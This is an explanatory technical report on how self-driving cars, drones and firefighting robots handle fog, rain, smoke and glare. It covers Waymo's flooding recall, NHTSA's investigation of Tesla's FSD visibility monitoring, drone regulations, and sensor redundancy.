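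Rain is usually measured as a rate in millimetres per hour, and US meteorologists call anything above about 7.6 mm an hour heavy. A daily total can hide periods of heavy rain. Central San Francisco received 58.7 mm on November 18, 2026, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). That averages only 2.4 mm an hour over 24 hours, but most of it fell in bursts that overwhelmed the drains. The depth of water on the road needs a separate limit because the rain rate doesn't measure it.

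Fire engineers measure smoke density by its extinction coefficient β, the same quantity as in fog. As a rule of thumb, people can see an unlit object through smoke from up to about 3/β metres away and an illuminated sign from up to about 8/β metres. When β is 1 per metre, a robot with an ordinary camera might detect a lit exit sign 8 m away but not a person lying 4 m away. For a thermal camera, the developer would have to measure β at thermal wavelengths and also set a temperature limit.

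The international standard ISO 34503 gives developers a common structure for describing operating conditions. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, it applies mainly to level 3 and level 4 systems. Each developer still has to find out which values its own system can handle. The system also has to detect when it has passed a limit, a problem central to a US investigation of Tesla.

### Slowing down, handing over and reaching a safe state

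When conditions worsen, the mildest response is to slow down. This gives the system more time and can keep it within its limits, as the table shows. But a car travelling at 17 mph on a motorway may be hit from behind by drivers who have not slowed as much, so below some speed it should leave the road.

Handing control to a person takes time. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, generally gives the driver ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 45 mph, a car travels about 200 m in that time. The system has to keep driving safely over that distance, in the conditions that triggered the handover request.

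A person asked to take over may not be ready, or may see no better than the system. SAE J3016 assigns the driver a role, but iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* explains that this role is what the design expects of the driver, who may not perform it. A driver who looks up from a film in dense fog knows less about nearby traffic than the system does. A remote operator may have only the car's camera images to work from.

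If nobody can take over, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition, the safest state available when it cannot continue. For a car, the best option is usually a legal parking place or an exit from the motorway. The hard shoulder is the next best, and stopping in the lane with hazard lights on is the last resort. The safer options need more perception. To use the hard shoulder, the car has to detect where the lane ends and whether anything is standing there, which it may no longer be able to do. A developer should therefore plan this manoeuvre around equipment likely to keep working after the failure, such as radar and a stored map.

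### When stopping creates a new danger

On March 31, 2026, a mass stoppage of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan showed the danger of stopping in traffic. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops across the city and that some passengers got out in moving traffic. Others were afraid to leave cars that had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with vehicles passing on both sides, according to The Republic. Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

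Weather did not cause the Wuhan stoppage, but fog would have made it much more dangerous. Suppose a driver travelling through fog at 65 mph first sees a stopped car 50 m ahead and takes 1.5 seconds to start braking. By then only about 6 m remain, so the driver hits the car at about 61 mph. Hazard lights may be visible from further away than the car, but they do not show that the car has stopped.

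In a burning building, a robot that stops may overheat, block a corridor that firefighters need, or lose its radio link. Retreating the way it came is often better, because the robot has already mapped that route. But fire can close the route, so the robot should turn back while it still has a way out.

A flying drone can only hover, fly on or come down. Hovering drains the battery, and fixed-wing drones cannot do it. Landing immediately could put the drone on a person, a road or the fire. An automatic return in a straight line may lead back through the smoke and requires enough charge. A drone 2 km away that flies at 10 m/s needs 200 seconds to return in still air, but 400 seconds against a 5 m/s wind. The pilot therefore has to treat the remaining charge as an operating limit and plan more than one place to land.

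### What robotaxi companies permit, and when they stop

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in California, covers all hours, all speed limits, and all rain and fog, but gives no figure for visibility or rain rate. The software tends to drive more slowly in thicker fog or heavier rain, and the company may restrict some or all of its cars in certain weather. If a car encounters conditions outside the restrictions in force, it is designed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition.

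Waymo (2022) described using its weather research to inform its ODDs, so the company probably uses numerical limits that it doesn't publish. Without them, outsiders cannot check whether a car that drove into dense fog was inside its limits. Chinese operators are similarly broad when they tell investors that their robotaxis can handle adverse or extreme weather.

Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026 with cars that have heated, self-cleaning sensors. Scott Moura, a professor at Berkeley, said in KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026) that it remained to be seen whether the cars would be safer there in adverse weather. In late November, the company was still testing in snow and winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

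Flooding led to Waymo's main weather recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Perception had worked, at least in part, but the software chose the mildest fallback, slowing down, when the car needed to stop.

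As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating scope the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) confirms that the company was still developing a final remedy on May 11. Despite these restrictions, a Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta later that month, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that the company had suspended service in six cities by May 25.

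During the November storm in San Francisco, Waymo followed the forecast for hours and reduced its fleet, but it did not stop the service until about 11 a.m., when streets were already under water. According to Infobae, the mayor said at least five cars were stuck. One passenger waited half an hour before remote operators moved the car to the right-hand lane. It is unclear whether the software had stopped all of these cars or the water had disabled some of them. Either way, a stationary car at a flooded junction blocks traffic, including ambulances.

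The following week, Waymo acted earlier, pausing its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the next storms arrived. It said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews. A pause based on a forecast does not depend on each car judging the depth of a puddle, but it takes cars off streets that stay dry. It also helps little with a fog bank or a burst of smoke that nobody has forecast.

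A system may also be barred from part of its ODD for reasons other than weather. Waymo's statement lists freeways, but California barred its cars from them in November 2026 after several drove into construction zones. The company then stopped operating on freeways across the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

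### US rules for drones at night and beyond sight

Drone law sets some of the numerical limits missing from Waymo's statement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates most commercial drones under Part 107, which it finalised in 2016 for aircraft of up to 55 pounds. According to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight*, a 2021 amendment allowed some night flights. A pilot with the required training can now fly after dark without a waiver if the drone carries an anti-collision light visible for three miles.

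Part 107 also requires visibility of at least three miles (4.8 km), as observed from the control station. Visibility here means the distance at which a person can identify prominent unlit objects by day or prominent lit objects at night. Meeting the requirement at night is therefore little evidence that a drone's camera could detect an unlit power line. A measurement at the control station also does not show how clear the air is inside a smoke plume a kilometre away.

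The pilot or an observer must normally be able to see the drone throughout the flight. Flying beyond visual line of sight requires a waiver or other special permission. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) explains that Part 108, a rule the FAA proposed in August 2025, would make such flights routine for qualified operators, without case-by-case waivers. Operators would have to train their staff, keep detailed records and protect their systems against cyberattack, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

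Part 108 was not yet in force in early December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since July 10 and that the legal deadline was December 7. In July, a senior transport official said the final version would closely follow what was already public, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* (2026). Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. This would be difficult in smoke because a pilot has little chance of seeing a small drone in time.

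### Europe's specific operations risk assessment

The European Union sorts drone flights by risk. Flights in the "open" category need no individual authorisation, but the drone must weigh under 25 kg, stay within sight, fly no more than 120 m above the ground, and carry a flashing green light at night. Most flights beyond sight belong to the "specific" category, for which the operator usually needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority. The main way to obtain one is a specific operations risk assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities.

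The operator first describes the flight, including the area, the height and what the drone will do if it leaves its planned path. The drone's size and speed, and the number of people below it, then determine a ground risk class. In version 2.5 of the method, a drone up to 1 m across, flying at up to 25 m/s over an area with 50 to 500 people per square kilometre, starts in class 4. Measures such as a parachute can lower the class. The chance of meeting crewed aircraft determines a separate air risk class, from a to d.

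Together, the two classes determine an assurance level from I to VI. Ground class 4 with air class b, typical of low flight over the countryside, gives level III. Higher levels require the operator to supply stronger evidence about the drone, the crew and the procedures. The operator also has to define the environmental conditions for safe flight in measurable terms and keep to them. A minimum visibility and a maximum wind speed could meet this requirement, but "no heavy smoke" would not.

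The method assesses the danger that the drone poses to people on the ground and to other aircraft, but not whether the drone's camera finds the person it is looking for. A search drone could therefore be fully authorised to fly at night, beyond the pilot's sight and in thin smoke, although nobody has shown that its detector works in those conditions.

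## Noticing that visibility has been lost: the Tesla investigation

An operating limit protects people only if the system detects when conditions have passed it. Degradation detection identifies when sensor performance is no longer good enough, then warns the driver or triggers a fallback such as slowing down. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has been investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system copes with poor visibility since October 2024. The inquiry now centres on degradation detection.

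### Lost visibility and missed objects are separate problems

A detector produces a list of objects, and the list looks the same whether the lane is empty or the camera could not record the car in it. Suppose a car follows 60 m behind another into thickening fog. When the confidence score for the car ahead falls below the detector's threshold, the detector stops listing that car. Tracking software may keep its last position for a second or so. After that, the planner treats the lane as clear and may accelerate to the speed the driver has set. No fault warning appears, because all the equipment is working as designed.

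A visibility monitor, the software that performs degradation detection, must estimate how far away the camera could detect a car if one were present. In fog, it should report a shorter range even on an empty road, where the detector makes no errors. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the lidar detected the pedestrian from 100 m but the software misclassified her, so even a perfect visibility monitor would have reported no loss of visibility.

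A monitor's most serious failure is giving no alarm, because the car then continues at full speed and the driver has no prompt to take over. A late alarm may be no better, depending on the speed. Alarms in conditions the system could have handled do harm more slowly, as drivers learn to ignore alarms.

Needless alarms are hard to avoid because visibility is good most of the time. Suppose it is poor for one hour in every hundred, and a monitor gives an alarm for 90% of that hour and for 1% of the clear hours. Drivers would get 54 minutes of justified alarms and 59 minutes of needless ones. A developer can reduce the needless alarms by raising the monitor's threshold, but the monitor will then miss more periods of poor visibility.

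### What one, three or ten seconds of warning allow

The table shows what happens if a stopped car is in the lane and the driver brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road. The assumed delay between the alert and braking is 1.5 seconds for a driver watching the road and 2.5 seconds for a driver looking elsewhere. Real delays vary widely, and some are much longer.

| Warning | Speed | Distance left | Driver watching the road | Driver looking away |
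|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 45 mph | 20 m | Hits at 45 mph | Hits at 45 mph |
| 1 s | 65 mph | 29 m | Hits at 65 mph | Hits at 65 mph |
| 3 s | 45 mph | 60 m | Stops with 1 m to spare | Hits at 36 mph |
| 3 s | 65 mph | 87 m | Hits at 34 mph | Hits at 57 mph |
| 10 s | 45 mph | 201 m | Stops | Stops |
| 10 s | 65 mph | 291 m | Stops | Stops |

A one-second warning is useless here because the car reaches the obstacle before either driver touches the brake. With ten seconds' warning at 65 mph, the driver could take almost eight seconds to react and still stop. Three seconds is enough to stop only at the lower speed and only for an attentive driver, but the driver needs to brake less if the car ahead is moving. A driver doing 65 mph who gets three seconds' warning of a car doing 25 mph can start braking 1.5 seconds later and still avoid it.

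A monitor that reacts only when the car ahead fades from the image cannot give ten seconds of warning. In fog with 50 m visibility, a car at 65 mph covers that distance in 1.7 seconds. The monitor has to react to the fog itself, either while the fog bank is a few hundred metres ahead or as soon as visibility begins to fall.

### From radar and cameras to cameras alone

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can steer, brake and accelerate, but it is a level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road at all times. In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the company developed a degradation detection system as part of this change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

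On November 28, 2023, a Tesla with FSD switched on struck and killed a pedestrian in reduced visibility. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, under an order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. NHTSA also refers to updates that Tesla made in response to known crashes, which supports a connection that the dates alone would not prove.

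NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash was fatal, and another reportedly injured someone. The inquiry covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

At this stage, NHTSA's first set of questions, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), defined the alleged defect broadly, as a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. It also suggested that the drivers may not have known they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. A robotaxi company decides whether fog is too thick to drive in, but with FSD that decision falls to a driver who may never have heard of an operational design domain and doesn't know how far away the cameras can detect a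 stopped car.

### The March 2026 upgrade

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they are known to have failed. The estimate is higher than in 2024 at least partly because the inquiry now includes cars from the 2025 and 2026 model years.

In the upgrade, NHTSA also narrowed the alleged defect to the degradation detection system, which it suspects of failing to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The record contains nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. An alert that late probably leaves the driver no more time than in the one-second rows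 of the table. NHTSA does not state in its summaries whether the driver in the fatal crash received an alert.

Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD again alerted the driver late or not at all. In each of these crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, as in the fog example. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related, and believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

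Tesla calculated that its update may have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls this a failing grade. The result is poor, but it is not a detection rate, because NHTSA counted these incidents for ending in crashes, and a drive with a timely alert would usually not end in one. Nor does "may have affected" mean that the update would have prevented the three crashes, since an earlier alert could still have come too late. The other six incidents are more telling, because by Tesla's own account the update would probably not have changed them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

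NHTSA is still investigating these allegations and has not found that the cars have a defect. The agency wrote that the available data "raise concerns". Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* overstates the same document by reporting it as a finding that the system fails to warn drivers. According to the article, NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be about September 2027, and then closes the case or presses for a recall.

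### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, contains 24 numbered requests. Together they are a fairly complete list of what an outsider would need to know to judge a visibility monitor.

The most useful request breaks the warning into separate delays. For each kind of condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, Tesla has to give the time between these events:

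- The obscurity comes into view, and the system recognises it.
- The system recognises it, and decides whether to stay engaged.
- The system first detects it, and alerts the driver.
- The system alerts the driver, and disengages.

Delays that can look short when measured separately add up to a long distance. If recognition takes two seconds and the alert follows one second later, a car at 65 mph travels 87 m before the driver knows anything is wrong. A driver who is looking away needs 2.5 seconds to start braking, which adds 73 m, and braking adds 60 m, for a total of 220 m. Tesla also has to list any conditions that the system cannot recognise at all. This is probably the hardest part to answer, because a company learns of such conditions mainly from tests or crashes in which the monitor gave no alarm.

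The investigators also ask Tesla for the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with the visibility range or fog density at which Tesla measured them. An engineer could use these figures to calculate a safe speed for each condition, as in the earlier table of speeds in fog.

NHTSA also asks how often two versions of the monitor, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, are right. For each version, it requests the threshold and the number of correct alarms, needless alarms, missed alarms and correct silences. It separately asks about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and about any resulting increase in missed detections. The agency is evidently checking whether Tesla accepted more missed alarms in exchange for fewer needless ones.

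In 2024, an update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers who are looking away from the screen most need the warning, but they may not notice a silent yellow message. A quieter alert is, however, less irritating when the warning is unnecessary. NHTSA asked for the reasons for the change and any tests of its effect on safety.

### "Radar Saves Us"

Tesla had already submitted a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA described it as particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of driving with cameras alone. The agency asked for related emails and meeting notes, supporting safety assessments, test records, and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

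The title alone does not show that Tesla's engineers knew radar would have prevented the crashes. The document's contents are not public. It might describe cases in which radar detected something the cameras missed, or it might examine a claim that radar did so and reject it. NHTSA's request for the document shows that the agency considers it important.

### Direct photon counting

Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. NHTSA asked which cars and software versions have it, how Tesla tested it in reduced visibility, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

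The name suggests that the driving model receives something close to the camera chip's raw readings instead of a processed image. This could help in glare, because the processing compresses very bright and very dark areas and loses detail in both. It could not recover detail from pixels that the glare has already saturated.

Raw readings would help less in fog, where little of the light from a distant object reaches the camera. The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly by about its square root, so a count of 5,000 varies by about 71, or 1.4%. In fog with 100 m visibility, an object 150 m away keeps only about 1.1% of its contrast, which is less than the noise in a single pixel. Averaging over many pixels reduces the noise, but a small object covers few of them.

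NHTSA also asked whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds because of photon counting. If Tesla had loosened them because it thought the cameras could now handle glare, drivers would get fewer warnings, and their safety would depend more on the new method working.

### Why ordinary darkness is mostly outside the inquiry

The July letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as airborne particles or light sources that prevent the system from classifying objects or the road ahead. A footnote adds that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear general rain. The 2024 letter uses nearly the same wording.

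A night-time crash in fog therefore counts, because headlights do not clear fog, and a crash in the glare of oncoming headlights may count too. But if FSD hit a darkly dressed pedestrian on an unlit road in clear air, the crash would probably fall outside the definition, even though low beams reveal such a person only at about 50 to 60 m. Because the footnote's wording is that headlights "may" clear darkness, it is somewhat unclear whether hitting a person just beyond their reach would count. Either way, the investigation will provide little evidence of how well FSD detects pedestrians on ordinary dark roads.

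The footnote similarly says that exposure compensation may deal with glare from light shining into a camera. The inquiry still covers glare, which the letter lists with fog and airborne dust as a relatively common condition.

### Tesla's position

Tesla's main answer to concerns about FSD is that a person is supervising it. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, noted in an email to Tesla that its manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and remain attentive at all times, and that the company had told the agency the same. Level 2 driving requires the driver to be ready with or without a warning. Drivers can also see fog without an alert.

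A driver can see fog without knowing how much of the road it hides from the cameras. Low sun may shine directly into a camera while a visor shades the driver's eyes, and smooth driving doesn't show that the camera's view has worsened. In its July letter, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening.

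Public statements about FSD also weaken the argument that drivers know its limits. The letter quotes 15 of them, most of them posts by the company or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. Musk replied to a post about FSD's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla wrote in another post that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. A driver who believed these posts would have little reason to take over when fog appeared.

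Jalopnik quotes Musk as saying that Tesla removed radar because the cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. In other words, he thought radar added more false information than useful information. That could be true on average but false in fog, where the cameras record much less and radar is almost unaffected.

### What Tesla has answered, and what has happened since August

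Tesla has given NHTSA a lot of information, but most of the technical detail is confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks the agency to keep the marked parts of the company's first response secret permanently. Tesla argued that these parts describe how FSD works in reduced visibility and would help competitors, and that people could use them to smear the brand. In a memo, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until January 31, 2025 to answer the question about its warnings and alerts. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later response that has no public version.

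Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on August 12. The day after Tesla asked for more time, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, driver alerts and the details of each crash. Answers about time delays, detection distances, alarm counts and the reasons for removing the chime were still due on August 12.

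That extension, granted on August 6, appears to be the latest public step in the inquiry. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) lists events up to October and a few scheduled later, but nothing on this case after the March upgrade. As of early December 2026, there is no public account of Tesla's August and September answers, and NHTSA has not announced a recall or a decision to close the case.

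Meanwhile, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to a first group of customers on November 21, 2026, with a wide release planned for December. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the company claims a 25-fold improvement in handling safety-critical cases and better speed control in bad weather. If the car now slows sooner in fog, that would reduce the danger even with an imperfect monitor. But the published notes don't break down the 25-fold figure by visibility or mention any change to degradation warnings.

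According to the same notes, driver monitoring now works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, which should help catch inattentive drivers. But it is less strict in the faster driving modes, which may let drivers look away for longer at the speeds where they need the most warning.

### How a monitor can measure lost visibility

The most direct method is to measure the quality of the image, for example its sharpness, its contrast or the share of saturated pixels. In daylight fog, a monitor can go further and estimate visibility from two similar objects at known distances, such as lane markings. If their contrasts are C1 at distance d1 and C2 at a greater distance d2, Koschmieder's law gives:

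β = ln(C1/C2) / (d2 − d1)

If markings have 45% contrast at 20 m and 18% at 50 m, β is ln(2.5)/30, or about 0.031 per metre, and visibility is about 98 m. The car could then compare this distance with its operating limit. The method fails when the markings are worn unevenly or a truck hides them. The law also assumes uniform light, which headlights don't provide. Simpler measures can also fail, because a snowy field has little contrast even in clear air.

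An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual an image is compared with the training data. The driving model turns each image into a list of numbers, x. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance D, where μ is the average list for the training images and Σ describes how the numbers vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

If only one number describes each image, D is how many standard deviations the image lies from the average. A high score can reveal conditions that nobody thought to list, such as ash or insects on the lens. But D measures how unusual an image is, not how poor the visibility is. A carnival parade in bright sunshine may score high. Dense fog may score low if the training data contained plenty of it, even though the camera still cannot record a car 60 m away.

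Checking for known landmarks tests the camera's range more directly. If a stored map shows a motorway sign that the camera normally detects from 150 m, and today the camera detects it only at 60 m, the range has fallen by more than half. The map must be up to date. If signs are a kilometre apart, a car at 65 mph gets only one check every 34 seconds, so it could enter a fog bank between checks. Between signs, the system can sometimes use vehicles ahead instead. If a steadily tracked car disappears without turning off or changing lanes, lost visibility is a likely explanation. This check might have helped in the crashes where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, though not in those where it never detected one.

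A monitor can also compare sensors. If radar detects a large object 80 m ahead but the camera shows an empty lane, one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before determining which. A car that relies only on cameras can compare one camera with another, which may reveal dirt on a single lens or sun shining into one of them. This comparison is much less useful in fog, which degrades all the cameras at once.

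Yan and colleagues' benchmark ObsDriveBench includes questions on whether a sensor records an object fully, partly or not at all, which is close to what a visibility monitor has to determine. Even the model trained on these questions was wrong about a third of the time. How much that matters depends on the type of error, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Answering "fully" for a car that the camera barely records would lead to a missed alarm, while the opposite mistake would lead to a needless one. The questions also don't measure how quickly a model would notice that visibility was falling.

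## Using several sensors, and the test of robots in smoke

Comparing readings from several sensors can reveal that visibility has fallen, and having several can let a machine keep working when one fails. Both uses depend on at least one sensor still recording useful data in fog or smoke where the others fail. Carmakers disagree about whether sensors other than cameras are worth having. A burning building is a harder test than a foggy road because smoke degrades lidar as well as cameras.

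### Redundancy, diversity and common-cause failure

A system has redundancy if more than one component can do the same job. It has diversity if those components work in different ways, as a camera and a radar do. A common-cause failure occurs when one condition disables several sensors or models at once. Two identical cameras side by side are redundant but not diverse. If one camera's cable breaks, the other still works, but fog degrades both.

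Suppose two sensors each miss 1 object in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both sensors. Those shared misses affect 1 object in 1,000. Each sensor also misses 9 objects in 1,000 for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide only by chance:

P(both miss) ≈ 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

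Two sensors that share a cause of failure both miss about 1 object in 925, roughly eleven times as many as two independent sensors would. Adding a third sensor exposed to the same cause barely helps, because all three still miss about 1 object in 1,000. Three fully independent sensors would all miss only 1 in a million.

Weather can make sensors fail together even when they share no parts. Suppose 1% of objects appear in fog, and two cameras each miss half of those and about 0.5% of the rest. Each camera still misses about 1 object in 100, but both cameras miss the same object about 1 time in 400, because so many of their misses happen in fog. If a radar that misses 1 object in 100 in any weather replaces one of the cameras, the rate at which both sensors miss the same object falls back to 1 in 10,000.

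Diverse sensors can also rely on the same software. In the Tempe crash, lidar and radar both detected the pedestrian, but a single program classified her, and its errors made both detections much less useful.

These calculations assume that the car reacts when either sensor reports a person, so it also reacts to every false alarm from either one. If it reacts only when both report a person, false alarms become rare, but the car misses almost 2 people in 100, more than with either sensor alone.

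### The argument for cameras alone

Tesla is the best-known advocate of driving with cameras alone. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo contro Tesla*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says cameras are enough for safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy, although experts have long insisted on lidar, radar and detailed maps. Waymo, which uses all of these, disagrees.

The argument for cameras starts from the fact that people drive by sight. Visible light is therefore enough for a driver with human eyes and a human brain, in conditions that people can handle. But this doesn't establish that present cameras and software are enough, or that human performance is a good standard in the dark, when about three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths occur. In fog, a camera-only car has roughly the same handicap as a person. It could still be safe if it slowed down as a careful driver would, but to do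 that it has to detect the loss of visibility, and NHTSA suspects that this function is failing in Teslas.

Another premise is that conflicting sensor readings lead to errors. If radar detects an obstacle and the camera shows an empty lane, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice leads to needless braking or a collision. Musk's complaint that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio is a version of this premise.

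A robotics experiment gives it some support. For *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026), Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues drove a wheeled robot along a 26 m path in a Swedish tunnel and calculated its position from different sets of sensors. The table gives the errors in clear air, presumably in metres, measured against the path that the lidar recorded.

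| Sensors used with motion sensors | Position error |
|---|---|
| One radar | 0.97 |
| Two radars | 1.03 |
| Four radars | 2.33 |
| Six radars | 3.98 |
| Lidar and radars, all combined | 2.99 |
| Lidar and radars, leaving out inconsistent estimates | 2.17 |

Adding more radars made the result worse, so extra sensors can do harm. However, the added radars were all of the same type, so they brought no diversity. Leaving out inconsistent estimates reduced the error of the full set by 27%, although one radar alone still did better. The result is a reason to combine sensors carefully, but it gives little evidence about removing radar from a car in fog. A conflict between sensors can also serve as a warning to slow down.

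Training cannot restore light that never reached the camera. More data and better software could plausibly reduce errors of interpretation, though, such as failing to recognise an unusual vehicle. A model trained on enough driving might also learn to infer a hidden obstacle from the brake lights of other cars.

Waymo's evidence is less decisive than the company suggests. Motorpage's *Waymo усомнилась в подходе Tesla* reports an example from Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, in which lidar detected a pedestrian during a dust storm in Phoenix when the cameras recorded almost nothing. One example shows that this happens, but not how often. TecnoAndroid also cites the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. That record shows that several sensors and a map can work together, but doesn't establish how the same cars would have performed with cameras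 alone.

The two companies are also partly arguing about different products. Dolgov accepts that cameras may be enough for driver assistance, where a person supervises, but not for a car with no driver. Cost matters too. Musk has called lidar too expensive and unnecessary, and a cheaper system could be put in many more cars. The main technical disagreement is whether a car has to keep driving in poor visibility or only has to notice it and slow down or stop. A robot searching a burning building has to keep working in smoke because it can't wait for the air to clear.

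### What smoke and heat do to each sensor

Smoke can hide a wall from an ordinary camera at a distance of a few metres. It also scatters lidar pulses back to the sensor. *See Through Smoke*, from 2019, describes a robot whose lidar recorded objects that did not exist and missed real ones in a smoke-filled corridor.

Thermal cameras work well through fine, cool smoke, but a fire also changes the temperatures they measure. Hot gas collects under the ceiling and glows in the image. A polished metal door may reflect a flame's heat, so the fire appears in the wrong place.

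Radar is the least affected by smoke, but it gives a crude picture. The lidar on Mukherjee and colleagues' robot had a range of 100 m and measured up to 300,000 points a second. Each of the robot's radars had a range of 8 to 10 m and returned only a few scattered points, some of them false echoes from walls and floors.

Starr and Lattimer (2014) compared eleven sensors, including lidars, sonars, a night-vision device and several cameras, in smoke from real fires. *Rangefinding in Fire Smoke Environments*, which covers this Virginia Tech research, reports that radar and long-wave infrared cameras did best in both dense, cool smoke and light, hot smoke. Most later work on navigation in smoke relies on one of these two sensors.

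A robot also has to avoid places where it would overheat. *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots* (2026) points out that thermal maps usually give the temperature of objects, not of the empty space between them. A robot could therefore plan a clear route past a fire and still be damaged by the fire's radiation.

### Tracking position with a thermal camera

Satellite positioning rarely works inside a building, so a robot has to calculate its position by adding up its own movements, a method called odometry. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation and works in any smoke, but its errors grow quickly. A constant error b in acceleration produces a position error of bt²/2 after t seconds. If b is only 0.01 m/s², the estimate is off by 18 m after a minute. To correct this drift, the robot needs a second sensor that observes its surroundings.

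Research on this problem grew with the Subterranean Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2018 to 2021. Teams of robots searched tunnels, an unfinished nuclear power station and caves for objects such as mannequins and phones. They had no satellite positioning and little light, as in a burning building, but there was no real fire.

In thermal-inertial odometry, software finds distinctive points in a thermal image, such as the corner of a warm pipe, and locates them again in the next frame. It calculates the camera's movement from how the points shifted and combines this with the inertial readings. *Visual-Thermal Landmarks and Inertial Fusion for Navigation in Degraded Visual Environments* (2019) describes a drone that tracked points in both ordinary and thermal images while flying through a fog-filled room and a dark, dusty mine. The drone's own rotors can stir up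 such dust. *TP-TIO* (2020) compared thermal-inertial odometry with lidar in machine-generated smoke. The lidar map was already misaligned in light smoke, and in heavy smoke the thermal method gave the more accurate path.

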